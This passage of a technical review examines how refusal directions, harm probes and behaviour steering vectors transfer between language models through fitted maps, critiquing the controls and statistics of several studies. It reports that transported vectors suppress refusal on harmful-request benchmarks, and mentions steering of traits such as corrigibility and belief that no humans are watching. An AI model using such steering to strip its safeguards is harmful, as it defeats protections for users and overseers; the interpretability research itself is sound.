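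Probes have the same weakness. Converting a source probe w gives Kᵀw, where K is the reverse map. Because least squares is linear in the quantity it predicts, regressing the source probe's scores directly on the target's activations would also give Kᵀw. If those scores match the labels on the anchors, Kᵀw is the target's own least-squares probe for harm. It will then detect harm in new prompts as well as a native probe does, even if the source activations are random numbers.

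### How the anchors changed one result

Armstrong and colleagues varied the anchors while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. They used ridge maps to transfer refusal directions between chat models, over 100 source–target pairs, and added the mapped directions to the target's activations on harmless prompts. Recovery is the resulting rise in refusals as a share of the rise produced by the target's native direction.

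| Anchor prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| The same questions plus 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts | 102% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts alone | 101% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless prompts from other datasets | 88% |
| Maths word problems alone | 2% |

Just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, added to the ordinary questions, were enough to reach 102%.

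Their explanation is coverage. As the previous section showed, ridge shrinks a direction wherever the anchors vary little. Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a score between 0 and 1:

c = ‖Sr_S‖ / ‖r_S‖, with S = XXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The matrix S applies that shrinkage to r_S, so c is close to 1 when the anchors vary strongly along the refusal direction and 0 when they never do. They then assume that the target's activations are an affine function of the source's plus random noise, y = Ax + b + noise, both on the anchors and on the prompts that define refusal. Under this assumption, the angle θ between the expected transported and native directions satisfies

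sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ = ‖A‖‖r_S‖/‖Ar_S‖ is at least 1, and is large when A shrinks the refusal direction compared with others. The ordinary questions had a coverage of 0.88, which limits the angle to 28 degrees in the best case, κ = 1. Adding harmful and harmless prompts raised coverage to 0.995 and lowered that limit to 6 degrees.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the transfer of refusal "shows that the mechanism corresponds across models". The 102% figure can't support this, because their proposition assumes the linear correspondence in question, and the same recovery follows from the class-average argument without that assumption. Coverage and the artefact also rise together, since the anchor sets that vary most along refusal tend to include harmful prompts. In their own comparison, a direction computed inside the target from 16 labelled prompts of each kind recovered 97%,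 which shows how much the added prompts reveal about refusal.

The 54% figure is better evidence of transfer because the ordinary questions contain no harmful class for the map to average over, and random source directions sent through the same map recovered almost nothing. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 37% to 70%, but well above zero.

### Why a rotation is not immune

Bosco and Srinivasan recognise that a flexible map could produce the target's refusal direction by itself. They therefore repeat their tests with a rotation, which they say has "no freedom to synthesize a direction". The rotation comes from the cross-covariance of the anchors, however, and the cross-covariance contains the harmful/harmless contrast. With n anchors, half of them harmful, it splits into two parts:

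YXᵀ/n = ¼ r_T r_Sᵀ + C

Here C is the average cross-covariance within each class. The first part links only the source's refusal direction and the target's. If it is much larger than C, the leading pair of singular vectors is close to these two directions, and the fitted rotation maps the source's direction almost exactly onto the target's.

Two coordinates are enough to see this. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ along the first axis in both models. Within each class, however, the source's first axis varies with the target's second, and the source's second varies with the target's first, with the sign reversed. Judged by that ordinary variation, the correct rotation is a quarter turn, which leaves the transported refusal direction at right angles to the native one. Let w be the variance within a class along each axis, and let g be a quarter of the product of the two gaps between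 class means. The rows of the cross-covariance are then (g, −w) and (w, 0). The best rotation has the angle θ that maximises

g cos θ + 2w sin θ

This gives tan θ = 2w/g, and the cosine between the transported and native directions is g/√(g² + 4w²). Without harmful anchors, g is 0 and so is the cosine. The cosine is 0.71 when the class means are 2.8 standard deviations apart and 0.98 when they are 6.3 apart. The rotation produces this match even though it is inconsistent with the rest of the data.

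The number of free parameters also counts against the claim. A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space has about 8.4 million of them, and only 4,095 are needed to determine where one direction goes. A rotation can send any one direction to any other, but it can't align a whole collection of unrelated directions at once because it preserves the angles between them.

Armstrong and colleagues took 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts and computed the first principal component of the target's activations, using the categories only to choose its sign. Steering with that component recovered 92% of the native effect, which suggests that the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts is often the largest source of variation in the activations, or close to it.

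Bosco and Srinivasan's cosines fit this account. When they fitted rotations on raw activations, the mapped refusal directions of Llama and Mistral had cosines of only 0.68 and 0.35 with the native refusal direction of Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention. When they first standardised every coordinate to the same variance, the cosine rose to 0.998. They say a rotation fitted on raw activations aligns the coordinates with the most variance and leaves refusal poorly aligned. That is probably right, but standardising would also give the contrast a larger share of the cross-covariance, whether or not the models share anything else. It also rescales each coordinate separately, so the full conversion isn't rigid. Ridge maps that Sadeghi and Becker fitted on neutral text gave cosines of 0.53 to 0.81 in ten of twelve cases, but these were for truthfulness and sentiment directions in other models,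 so the comparison is only suggestive.

Researchers can check directly whether a single contrast dominates the fit. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) uses rotations to compare a model's activations under different prompts, and counts the singular values of the cross-covariance that exceed 1% of the largest. In a transfer study, a count close to one would mean that a single contrast had set the rotation. Researchers can also subtract each class's mean from its activations before the fit. This removes the r_T r_Sᵀ term, so any remaining alignment must come from variation within the classes.

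### What each control can exclude

A source made of random numbers is a good test of a control. If that source can still produce the result researchers hope to see, the control doesn't rule out the artefact. The table assumes that the source has enough random coordinates to fit its anchors exactly, and that the anchors include both classes in every row except the first.

| Control and hoped-for result | What it is meant to exclude | Can die rolls pass? |
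|---|---|---|
| Neutral anchors: transfer still works | The map learned the contrast from its anchors | No |
| Held-out harm categories: transfer still works | The direction depends on the topics in the anchors | Yes |
| Pairs shuffled across classes: transfer disappears | Any fitted map would do | Yes |
| Pairs shuffled within each class: transfer weakens | The class labels alone produce the transfer | No |
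| Random source directions: no effect | Anything sent through the map changes refusal | Yes |
| Permuted labels: no effect | Any mean difference between these texts would do | Yes |
| Unrelated concept: no effect on refusal | Any meaningful direction changes refusal | Yes |
| Unrelated concept: has its own effect in the target | The map has learned only one contrast | No |
| Native direction: works in the target | Nothing could steer the target at this layer and strength | Yes |

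Neutral anchors remove the class averages on which the artefact depends. Sadeghi and Becker use them for this reason. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call external tools, also does so, keeping harmful requests and violation labels out of the fit. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) likewise trains neither of its maps on refusal data. However, a map fitted on neutral text is less accurate on the concepts being transferred. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts that define their concepts. Successful transfer with neutral anchors is therefore convincing, but a partial loss may be due to an inaccurate map.

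Tests on held-out categories are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear. Bosco and Srinivasan leave each category of harmful prompt out of the fit in turn and test the transported probe on it. The transported probe does badly on the same categories as the target's own probe. They argue that a map which had merely found the target's refusal axis "would not know which categories are hard for the target". But any probe that lies along that axis would fail where the target's own probe fails, so the shared failures are what we should expect if the map had merely found the axis. Holding out a category does rule out the narrower possibility that the probe has learned the vocabulary of particular topics.

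The two kinds of shuffling test different things. Pairing source activations with target activations from random prompts also scrambles the classes. Both classes of source prompts then get a mix of harmful and harmless partners with nearly the same mean, so Mr_S shrinks towards zero. This would happen with a die-roll source too, yet Bosco and Srinivasan take the collapse of their transported probe under mismatched pairs as proof of a shared representation. Shuffling within each class keeps both class means and destroys everything else that links the prompts. If the transfer survives this shuffle, the labels are enough to explain it. The models may still share a representation, because with an exact fit even a genuine correspondence gives the same Mr_S before and after the shuffle.

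Mapping random source directions as a control can reveal when every output of a map affects refusal. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed (2026) in which a transported misalignment direction changed behaviour, but random and orthogonal directions changed it about as much. However, this control does not detect apparent transfer created by the choice of fitting prompts. In the example above, the map sends the source's three axes to directions whose cosines with the native direction are −0.71, −0.32 and −0.50, and only r_S reaches a cosine of exactly 1.

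When the anchors are harmful and harmless prompts, this control can also wrongly suggest that a transfer is unspecific. The fitted matrix contains the term r_T aᵀ, where a is the vector that best predicts the label from the source, so mapping any source direction v adds a component (a · v)r_T along the target's refusal direction. Bosco and Srinivasan found that mapped random directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the native refusal direction, which made the transfer look unspecific for one pair of models. They therefore removed the native component from each random direction before steering. The corrected control shows that the target's refusal axis matters more than an orthogonal axis, which steering with the native direction had already shown, but it leaves open what the source contributed.

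Permuting the labels gives a stricter version of the random control. Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the labels on the source's texts, recomputed the mean difference and sent it through the same map, which preserves everything except the concept. The 95th percentile of the resulting cosines was as high as 0.66 for some pairs, so a cosine of 0.6 may be little evidence that the concept transferred. Low cosines can also mislead, so geometric similarity is a poor substitute for a behavioural test. Two sentiment directions transported into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with the native direction, yet steered about 70% as strongly as it did.

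An unrelated concept tests the map best when the fitting data did not include that concept. Murphy and Brostow fitted their rotation on one set of words and tested it on words with different stems, so no single contrast among the fitting words could explain a successful transfer. A refusal study could do the same by mapping a sentiment direction into the target model and checking that it changes sentiment there.

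### Why a transfer can fail

A transported direction that has no effect can be misread just as easily, and the best safeguard is to test the target model's own direction at the same layer. In Qwen2.5-72B, Armstrong and colleagues found that the model's own refusal direction produced no refusals a quarter or half of the way through the layers, at any strength they tried. Three quarters of the way through, it made the model refuse every harmless prompt. A transfer test at the halfway point would have failed whatever the source model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) describes a similar case within one model. At layer 30, the refusal direction for Bashkir prompts was at right angles to the English one and had almost no effect on English prompts, but the Bashkir refusal signal peaked around layers 35–40. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*,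 Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) guard against this by finding a layer that works in each model before they fit a map between them.

A steering strength that suits one model may do nothing in another. Across Armstrong and colleagues' targets, the smallest strength at which the native direction made a model refuse half of the harmless prompts varied eightfold, even after scaling by the typical size of each model's activations. Too much strength can produce a false success. Bosco and Srinivasan discarded one result because most of the steered answers were incoherent and the judge had counted them as compliance. Instead of picking a strength by hand, Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at the point where each has changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

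Some target models have little refusal behavior for steering to change. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful prompts before any steering, so Armstrong and colleagues left it out as a target. In Codestral-Mamba, a coding model, Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harm from the activations almost perfectly, but amplifying the model's own refusal direction never made it refuse.

Poor anchors can also cause a failure. A map fitted on maths problems recovered 2% of the refusal effect, even though the same source directions steered the same targets well when sent through other maps. Researchers can predict this failure from the coverage score, which requires only the source's activations and the ridge penalty. Across Armstrong and colleagues' runs, recovery averaged 4% when coverage was below 0.8 and 99% when it was at least 0.95, though many of the high-coverage maps had harmful prompts among their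 anchors.

It is reasonable to conclude that the models really differ only if the native direction works at the same layer and strength, the anchors cover refusal, and the same map transfers other concepts. Such differences are plausible. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave identical safety training to small models that differed in their pre-training. For each jailbreak prompt, they measured how often a model failed to refuse. These rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two post-trained copies of one base model, but only 0.811 between models pre-trained on the same data with different random seeds. This difference in behaviour need not lie in the refusal direction, because a map could match two models' refusal directions perfectly even if different prompts activate them.

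## Matching the layers of two models

The maps described so far convert activations from one layer of the source model into activations at one layer of the target, so researchers have to choose which two layers to pair. The choice isn't obvious because models differ in depth. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has 16 layers and Qwen2.5-3B has 36. A direction that controls refusal at one layer can have no effect at another, as Armstrong and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-72B. A poor pairing can also make the map inaccurate, because the target layer may hold information that the source model hasn't computed by its chosen layer.

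### Fixed rules and similarity scores

The commonest rule pairs layers at equal relative depth. If the source has Lₛ layers and the target has Lₜ, target layer l is paired with source layer

⌊(Lₛ/Lₜ) · l⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With Qwen2.5-3B as the source and Llama-3.2-1B as the target, layer 8 of Llama goes with layer 18 of Qwen. A second rule counts back from the output, on the reasoning that the last layers of any model prepare its next token. Layer 8 of Llama is eight layers from the end, so its partner becomes layer 28 of Qwen. This rule works only if the source is at least as deep as the target.

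*Command-V* (2025) pairs layers by relative depth to transfer a fine-tuned behaviour from a donor model to a recipient. The behaviour comes from a copy of the donor fine-tuned through small added modules called adapters. The method records each model's last-token activations on a shared set of prompts as an activation profile. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a hundred prompts give a table of 100 rows and 4,096 columns at every layer. Command-V then fits a separate linear regression for each pair of layers.

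Alina Sudakov and colleagues compare several matching methods in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. Some of their results also bear on another option, using the layer where a probe reads the property best. They converted activations from Llama-3.2-1B into those of Qwen2.5-7B in seven ways, then looked for the Qwen layer whose probe best detected wrong answers to trivia questions. The best layer ranged from 2 to 21, out of 28, depending on the conversion. Probe results therefore depend as much on the conversion as on the model. A layer where a property is easy to read may also be a poor place to change it, as was the case for harm and refusal in Codestral-Mamba.

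Similarity scores avoid the need for a probe or a fitted map. The best known is centred kernel alignment (CKA). With the centred activations of the two layers as the columns of X and Y, XᵀX and YᵀY are tables of the dot products between every pair of prompts. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, each treated as one long vector:

CKA = ⟨XᵀX, YᵀY⟩ / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

It is 1 when the two layers arrange the prompts in the same way, whatever their widths and axes. But the directions along which the prompts vary most dominate the dot products. If refusal contributes little to that variation, two layers can have a high CKA and still represent refusal differently. (Researchers can instead compare layers on a chosen set of concepts.)

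### MATCHA's learned layer map

Sudakov and colleagues' method, MATCHA, learns which layers correspond and how to convert activations between the models at the same time. It takes the source model's last-token activations at all layers, x₁ to x_L, and predicts the target model's activations at all layers.

The first part is the layer map. Each target layer ℓ has a learned vector q_ℓ, called a query, and each source layer j produces a key k_j by multiplying its activation by a learned matrix. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length d, gives a score. A softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, then gives

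α_ℓj = softmax over j of (q_ℓ · k_j / √d)

x̃_ℓ = Σ_j α_ℓj x_j

so target layer ℓ receives a weighted average of the source's layers. The weights form a table that researchers can inspect. Because the keys depend on the activations, the table can differ from one prompt to the next.

The second part, the feature map, converts each average into the target's coordinates. It is a matrix followed by a small neural network that adds a nonlinear correction. Using the same map for every layer helps when prompts are scarce, because it can be trained on data from all the layers at once. The team trained on about 1,000 general instructions from the LIMA dataset, which is too few to determine a separate linear map for each pair of layers.

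The seven models were three Llama models, three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-2-2B, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters each. There was one map for each ordered pair of models, 42 in total. To test a map, the researchers converted the source model's activations on 300 held-out prompts and checked whether the nearest of the target model's 300 true activations belonged to the same prompt. Recall is the percentage of converted activations for which it did, and guessing would score 0.3%. Precision is the same measure with the search reversed, from each true activation to the nearest converted one. The table gives recall, with precision in brackets, in percent.

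| Method | Equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-V | 54 (40) | 62 (52) | 63 (47) |
| CKA weights | 54 (46) | 63 (56) | 57 (46) |
| Relative depth | 73 (92) | 76 (92) | 69 (86) |
| MATCHA | 83 (97) | 85 (96) | 81 (96) |

The relative-depth and CKA baselines use MATCHA's feature map and replace only its layer map, so the gain from each map can be estimated separately. Precision roughly doubles from Command-V to the relative-depth baseline. Both pair layers by the same stated rule, so most of that improvement must come from the shared, nonlinear feature map. Learning the layer map as well adds another 9 to 12 points of recall. But on a score computed from next-token predictions, MATCHA is barely ahead of relative depth, at 0.42–0.46 against 0.41–0.45.

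### Bands of layers

The learned tables follow relative depth only loosely. Later target layers draw on later source layers, but each draws on a band of neighbouring source layers. When the models differ in depth, the centre of this band drifts away from equal relative depth in the middle of the network. When Sudakov and colleagues kept only the highest-weighted source layer for each target layer, every retrieval score fell substantially. Keeping several layers gave better scores, and keeping all of them gave the best.

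That comparison is somewhat unfair to single layers, because the feature map was trained on averages of layers and then given a single layer. The relative-depth baseline is a fairer test, since its feature map was trained on single layers from the start, and it still does worse than MATCHA. Even so, the fact that MATCHA uses a band of layers is weaker evidence than it seems that the two models divide up their computation differently. Neighbouring layers of the residual stream have similar activations, so MATCHA can spread weight among them without doing much worse. The softmax also gives every layer some weight. Spreading the weight doesn't help by itself either, since the CKA weights are spread out too and do worse than relative depth.

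Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the correspondence may also depend on the prompt, because two versions of MATCHA with fixed weights did worse. However, their appendix also tests a version that averages MATCHA's table over held-out prompts and uses that average for every prompt. This version had the lowest prediction error of all the methods in 21 of the 42 pairs, compared with 15 for the full version. The averaged table failed badly in some other pairs, so it remains unclear whether the correspondence depends on the prompt.

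Maps involving Gemma were weaker than the rest, and their layer tables were less clearly structured. MATCHA's maps into Gemma reached only 0.30–0.32 on the next-token score.

### Steering refusal through MATCHA

In their steering experiments, Sudakov and colleagues use "target" for the model that supplies the vector and "source" for the model they steer. This report uses the usual names, so the source supplies the refusal direction.

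For each new token, the target model first runs normally. One MATCHA map converts the target's activations at every layer into the source model's coordinates, where the researchers apply the source's refusal direction at one layer. A second map converts both the edited and the unedited activations back. Subtracting the unedited result from the edited one gives a change for every layer of the target, which then processes the token again with those changes added. The subtraction cancels the error introduced by converting the activations to the source's coordinates and back.

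Neither map was trained on refusal data, so class averages among the anchors can't explain a successful transfer. The researchers did use some information from the target later, when they chose the steering strength and sign on a validation set that included 39 harmful prompts. The final tests used 387 prompts from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged from the paper's results for individual pairs. A higher rate means the transferred vector suppressed refusal more often.

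| Method | AdvBench | HarmBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, no layer map | 45 | 57 | 49 |
| MATCHA | 43 | 56 | 49 |
| CKA weights | 38 | 50 | 42 |
| Optimal transport (41 pairs) | 36 | 44 | 38 |
| Command-V | 35 | 48 | 41 |
| Relative depth | 31 | 43 | 35 |

Optimal transport, an older method, infers a soft matching of both layers and features. The plain network joins the activations from all of one model's layers into one long vector and predicts the corresponding vector for the other model.

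MATCHA steers better on average than the earlier methods, but the plain network steers as well as MATCHA without explicitly matching layers, even though it was much worse at retrieval. Similarly, CKA weights steer better than relative depth but did worse at retrieval. How accurately a map predicts activations is evidently a poor guide to how well it transfers refusal. The paper's text describes relative depth as the second-best method for steering, but in the detailed results it has the lowest average of the six.

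Much of that low average comes from eight pairs in which steering through the relative-depth map had almost no effect. They include all six transfers from Qwen2.5-3B, and in all eight the source is deeper than the target. Steering probably failed because a one-to-one rule leaves some source layers without a partner when the target has fewer layers, so an edit made at one of those layers is never carried back to the target. By the formula above, at least one layer of Qwen2.5-3B has no partner in any of the other six models. Command-V supposedly uses the same rule and didn't fail in these pairs, so the two implementations may round differently. Without the eight pairs, MATCHA's lead over relative depth shrinks from 13–14 percentage points to 5–7.

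Sudakov and colleagues plot the average rates without steering and with native vectors as a floor and a ceiling, but don't tabulate them. If the edit really had no effect in the eight failed pairs, their results show roughly how six of the seven models behave without steering: 0–4% on AdvBench, 1–10% on HarmBench and 0–6% on JailbreakBench. MATCHA's averages are far above these rates.

Results varied widely between pairs of models. On AdvBench, MATCHA's rate was 91% when transferring the vector from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.2-1B and 2% from Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-7B. The next table averages the HarmBench results for each model over its six partners.

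| Model | As target | As source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 | 70 |

Gemma's vectors worked well in other models, but other models' vectors had little effect in Gemma. Since every transfer uses maps in both directions, weak alignment with Gemma can't be the whole explanation. Gemma may be hard to steer even with its own vector. Results for each model steered with its own vector would settle this, but the paper gives only their average.

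In six of the twelve transfers from the two smaller Qwen models, the vector sign that worked best on the validation prompts was the one that should have made the target refuse more. The map may have reversed the direction, or a large push in almost any direction may disrupt refusal in those targets. Either way, these six transfers are poor evidence that the models share a refusal direction. The study didn't test random vectors or maps fitted on mismatched prompts, so it's unclear how much of the effect in the other 36 pairs is specific to refusal.

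Choosing the strength on the target model also helped. Using the strength that suited the source model instead lowered MATCHA's average on AdvBench from 43% to 36%, and the plain network's from 45% to 40%.

Sudakov and colleagues also transferred probes, but theirs detected wrong answers to trivia questions rather than harm. They converted the target's activations into the source's coordinates and applied the source's best probe. Across the three depth groups, AUROC was a modest 0.66–0.69 for MATCHA and 0.65–0.66 for relative depth. A version of MATCHA without the nonlinear correction had the best score in 11 of the 42 pairs, and the full version had the best score in nine. That fits Poppi and colleagues' finding that a linear map transferred a safety vector as well as a small network did.

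### What this means for conversions at a single layer

Most studies of refusal transfer convert a vector at one source layer and use it at one target layer. If each target layer really corresponds to a band, such a study uses only part of the relevant information. Suppose that the weights α are fixed and that the feature map is a single matrix W. With a refusal direction r_j at each source layer, the transported direction at target layer ℓ is

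W Σ_j α_ℓj r_j

A single-layer conversion keeps one term of this sum. This does no harm if the refusal directions of neighbouring layers are nearly parallel, because that term then points almost the same way as the whole sum and rescaling corrects its length. The loss is larger if the direction turns with depth. For example, if it turns by 20 degrees per layer, the source layer is two layers from the centre of a symmetrical band, and W preserves angles, then the transported direction has a cosine of 0.77 with the correct one. Adding it gives 77% of the intended shift, but ablating it removes only 59% of the native component.

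Matching a single layer can be enough when the conversion is good. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives every model one learned converter into a shared space and another out of it. The experiment takes an activation from a chosen layer of one model, converts it and inserts it at the corresponding layer of a second model, whose unmodified upper layers then predict the next token. This prediction matched the second model's normal prediction for 72–88% of tokens. In every direction of transfer tested, the match rate was 7.5 to 27.2 percentage points higher than the rate at which the two original models agreed with each other. One converted layer evidently supplied most of the information required by the upper layers, which makes sense because a change to the residual stream at one layer carries forward to all later layers.

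A successful transfer between one pair of layers is as convincing as its controls, however the two models' layers actually correspond. A failure is harder to interpret because another pairing might have worked. However, two models with 16 and 36 layers have 576 possible pairings, and the best of 576 results will look good partly by luck. Researchers who search this way need to choose the pairing on one set of prompts, test it on another, and run the same search with a random vector for comparison.

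## Transfer between smaller and larger models of one family

Developers often release a model in several sizes. These versions are good candidates for transfer because they usually share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and most of their training data. The practical benefit would also be large, since a safety team could develop an intervention on a small model and use it in a larger one that costs far more to study.

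Meta made the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, that is, removing parts of the network and retraining the rest. Mistral AI has described a similar procedure for its Ministral 3 family. A pruned model may keep some of the original model's coordinates, much as a chat model keeps its base model's. Transfer between such models is therefore weaker evidence that separate training runs converge on one representation. Meta trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 separately, so transfer between them is a better test.

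### A map built from the vocabulary

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a map between two models without running either on any text. Every language model has a vector for each token, called its unembedding, which it uses to score that token as the next one. Models in the same family that share a tokenizer have the same tokens, so their unembeddings can be paired by token. They fitted a least-squares map on 100,000 of these pairs and applied it to steering vectors taken from inside the source model.

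The researchers first checked whether models in the same family have similar relationships between their token vectors. For 20,000 random tokens, they computed the cosine between every pair of token vectors in each model, then correlated these cosines across models. The correlations were high within the GPT-2 family and between the unembeddings of the Llama 3 models, but low within Gemma 2. They ran steering tests only in the GPT-2 and Llama families, so they did not test transfer within Gemma 2, where it seemed least promising.

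The Llama experiments used existing steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, survival instinct, corrigibility and refusal. Each test question offers two answers, one of which shows the behaviour, and the score is the probability the model assigns to that answer. Vectors from the 1B and 3B models mostly moved the 8B model's score in the same way as its native vector, across a range of strengths. The results appear only as graphs, so the size of any shortfall is hard to judge.

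"Refusal" also has an unusual meaning in this test. One sample question is whether there is a God, and the answer counted as a refusal is that the model has no personal beliefs. Steering towards that answer makes the model less willing to give opinions, which may have little to do with refusing harmful requests.

Lee and colleagues subtracted toxicity vectors in GPT-2 models while the models continued 1,199 prompts known to draw out toxic text. They tested vectors from one model size in another, using the small, medium, large and XL models. A transferred vector usually reduced toxicity about as much as the model's own. Neither experiment includes a random vector for comparison, so some of the reduction could come from disturbing the model.

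Some evidence suggests that the vectors kept their meaning. The team checked which unembeddings were closest to a transported vector. A vector for preferring immediate rewards, moved from the 8B model to the 3B, was close to "simpler" and "immediate". At a later layer, the reversed vector was close to "waiting". These are chosen examples, but an arbitrary vector would be unlikely to be close to such words.

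This map's success in GPT-2 and Llama is slightly surprising. An unembedding scores activations with a dot product, as a probe does, so it should follow the probe rule when coordinates change, whereas steering vectors follow the steering rule. The two rules agree up to scale when the change is a rotation, so the map may work because models within each family are related by something close to a rotation.

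Another explanation, from Lee and colleagues, is that a vector added halfway through the model can persist to the output, where it raises the scores of tokens whose unembeddings are similar to it. If the steering vectors work mainly this way, they transfer more because the models share a vocabulary than because the models have the same mechanism for refusing.

### Refusal in Gemma 2

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes that an affine map relates the activations of any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. The argument is based on four assumptions: an activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, all models trained on the same data have the same features, each model compresses those features linearly into its own smaller space, and both models activate the features equally on the same text. Undoing one model's compression and applying the other's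 would then convert the first model's activations into the second's.

The researchers looked for direct evidence with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many recurring features and give each one a vector. They took 16,384 feature vectors from each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, paired them by index number, and fitted a linear map from the 9B set to the 2B set. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, far smaller than for random matrices, and they call this strong evidence.

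It looks much weaker after a simple calculation. The two autoencoders were separate training runs, so feature 500 in one need not match feature 500 in the other. If every feature vector has length 1, the usual convention for these autoencoders, the whole 2B set has a norm of √16,384 = 128. The fit has 3,584 free coefficients for each coordinate of the 2B model. Even for two unrelated sets, it would leave an error of about

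128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384) ≈ 113

The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were on a larger scale. The hypothesis therefore depends on the steering tests.

Bello and colleagues fitted maps from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B on ten million tokens. One map used only the Pile, and another, for the chat versions, replaced a third of the text with real conversations between users and chatbots. Some of those conversations include unsafe requests, but they fitted neither map on the prompts that define refusal. By contrast, according to Bello and colleagues, concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) trained its maps on the data used to derive the steering vectors and had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

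They computed a refusal vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then steered the 9B model with it while the model answered harmful requests. They report that the transported vector had the same effect as the native one. GPT-4.1 rated whether each answer was harmless. The team had meant to ask whether the model refused, but GPT-4.1 answered "no" to that question whether or not it had. They rated only 15 answers at each steering strength. An average of 15 yes-or-no ratings has a standard error of up to 0.13, so the test could not reliably detect a difference of 30 percentage points between two vectors.

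The paper's formula for transporting a vector adds the map's offset, which should cancel because a direction is a difference between activations. If the code does the same, every transported vector contains the same extra term, which is unrelated to the behaviour.

A larger experiment used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as narcissism and willingness to accept correction. At each steering strength, the team correlated the 9B model's preferences under the transported vector with those under the native one. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 for favouring immediate reward to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching.

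Those correlations overstate the agreement because the same model answers the same questions both times, and its preferences vary from question to question with or without steering. With no steering, the correlation would be 1. The average shift each vector causes, compared with the shift from a random vector, would be more informative.

### Response language in Gemma 2

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used the same two sizes of Gemma 2 and reported enough detail to show where transfer fails. They trained two affine maps together, one in each direction, on English-dominated web text, and penalized the maps for failing to undo each other. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the most similar layer in the larger one. Both layers are just over three quarters of the way through their models. Bello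 and colleagues had used the same layer number in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but only halfway through the 9B.

The conversion was far from exact. When Chen and colleagues fed converted 2B activations into the upper layers of the 9B model, its next-token loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from 2.36 to 3.28, which is worse than the 2B model's own loss of 2.52. Converting from 9B to 2B raised the 2B model's loss only from 2.52 to 2.73. Predicting a larger model's activations from a smaller model's seems to be harder than the reverse.

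For steering, they subtracted a model's mean activation on English text from its mean activation on the same text in another European language. They then set the activation's component along this vector to its typical value for that language, which they recalculated in the receiving model. None of the 163 test prompts asked for a particular language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the intended language for some of the 20 languages.

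| Language | 9B, native | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, native | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85 | 83 | 81 | 79 |
| Spanish | 80 | 69 | 74 | 69 |
| French | 9 | 69 | 83 | 77 |
| Portuguese | 9 | 62 | 76 | 63 |
| Swedish | 79 | 31 | 69 | 48 |
| Danish | 65 | 14 | 42 | 25 |
| Greek | 87 | 4 | 85 | 48 |
| Czech | 55 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Average of all 20 | 32 | 22 | 54 | 29 |

Without steering, at most 1% of answers were in the intended language. German vectors transfer almost perfectly in both directions between the 2B and 9B models. For Greek and Czech, the 9B model's own vectors steer it well, but vectors from the 2B model hardly work on it.

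Languages that are more common in web text transferred better, which suggests that coverage was a problem, since English web text contains a fair amount of German but very little Czech. Chen and colleagues also got weaker results with vectors for following formatting instructions, so language wasn't the only difficulty.

In French, Portuguese, Italian and Dutch, the vector from the 2B model worked far better in the 9B model than the 9B model's own vector did. Its own vectors had success rates of 9% or less in nine languages that are consecutive in the paper's alphabetical table, from French to Romanian. In eight of those nine, the 2B model's own vectors had success rates of at least 40% in the 2B model. A fault in one batch of runs would explain this pattern more simply than a property of those languages, so the result is weak evidence that the smaller model represents them more cleanly.

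A separate analysis of GPT-2 suggests that how well one vector transfers is a poor predictor of how well another will. It sorted autoencoder features by whether they stayed active when a sentence kept its structure but changed its subject. Features tied to structure transferred fairly consistently, while those tied to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. Refusal depends on what a request means, so refusal directions probably transfer less predictably than structural features.

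### Directions for unsafe tool calls

Many chat models can call external tools, for example to query a database or send a message. A model may refuse a request in words and still make the harmful call. In *PRISM*, Giovana Bonás and colleagues looked for a direction that controls the call itself and tried to transfer it to larger models.

Their scenarios give a model some workplace tools and a harmful request, such as to screen out job applicants who went to public school or live in poor neighbourhoods. An answer is unsafe if it contains a valid tool call that would have real consequences and advance the harm, regardless of the surrounding text. In the main tests, the researchers recorded the calls without executing them.

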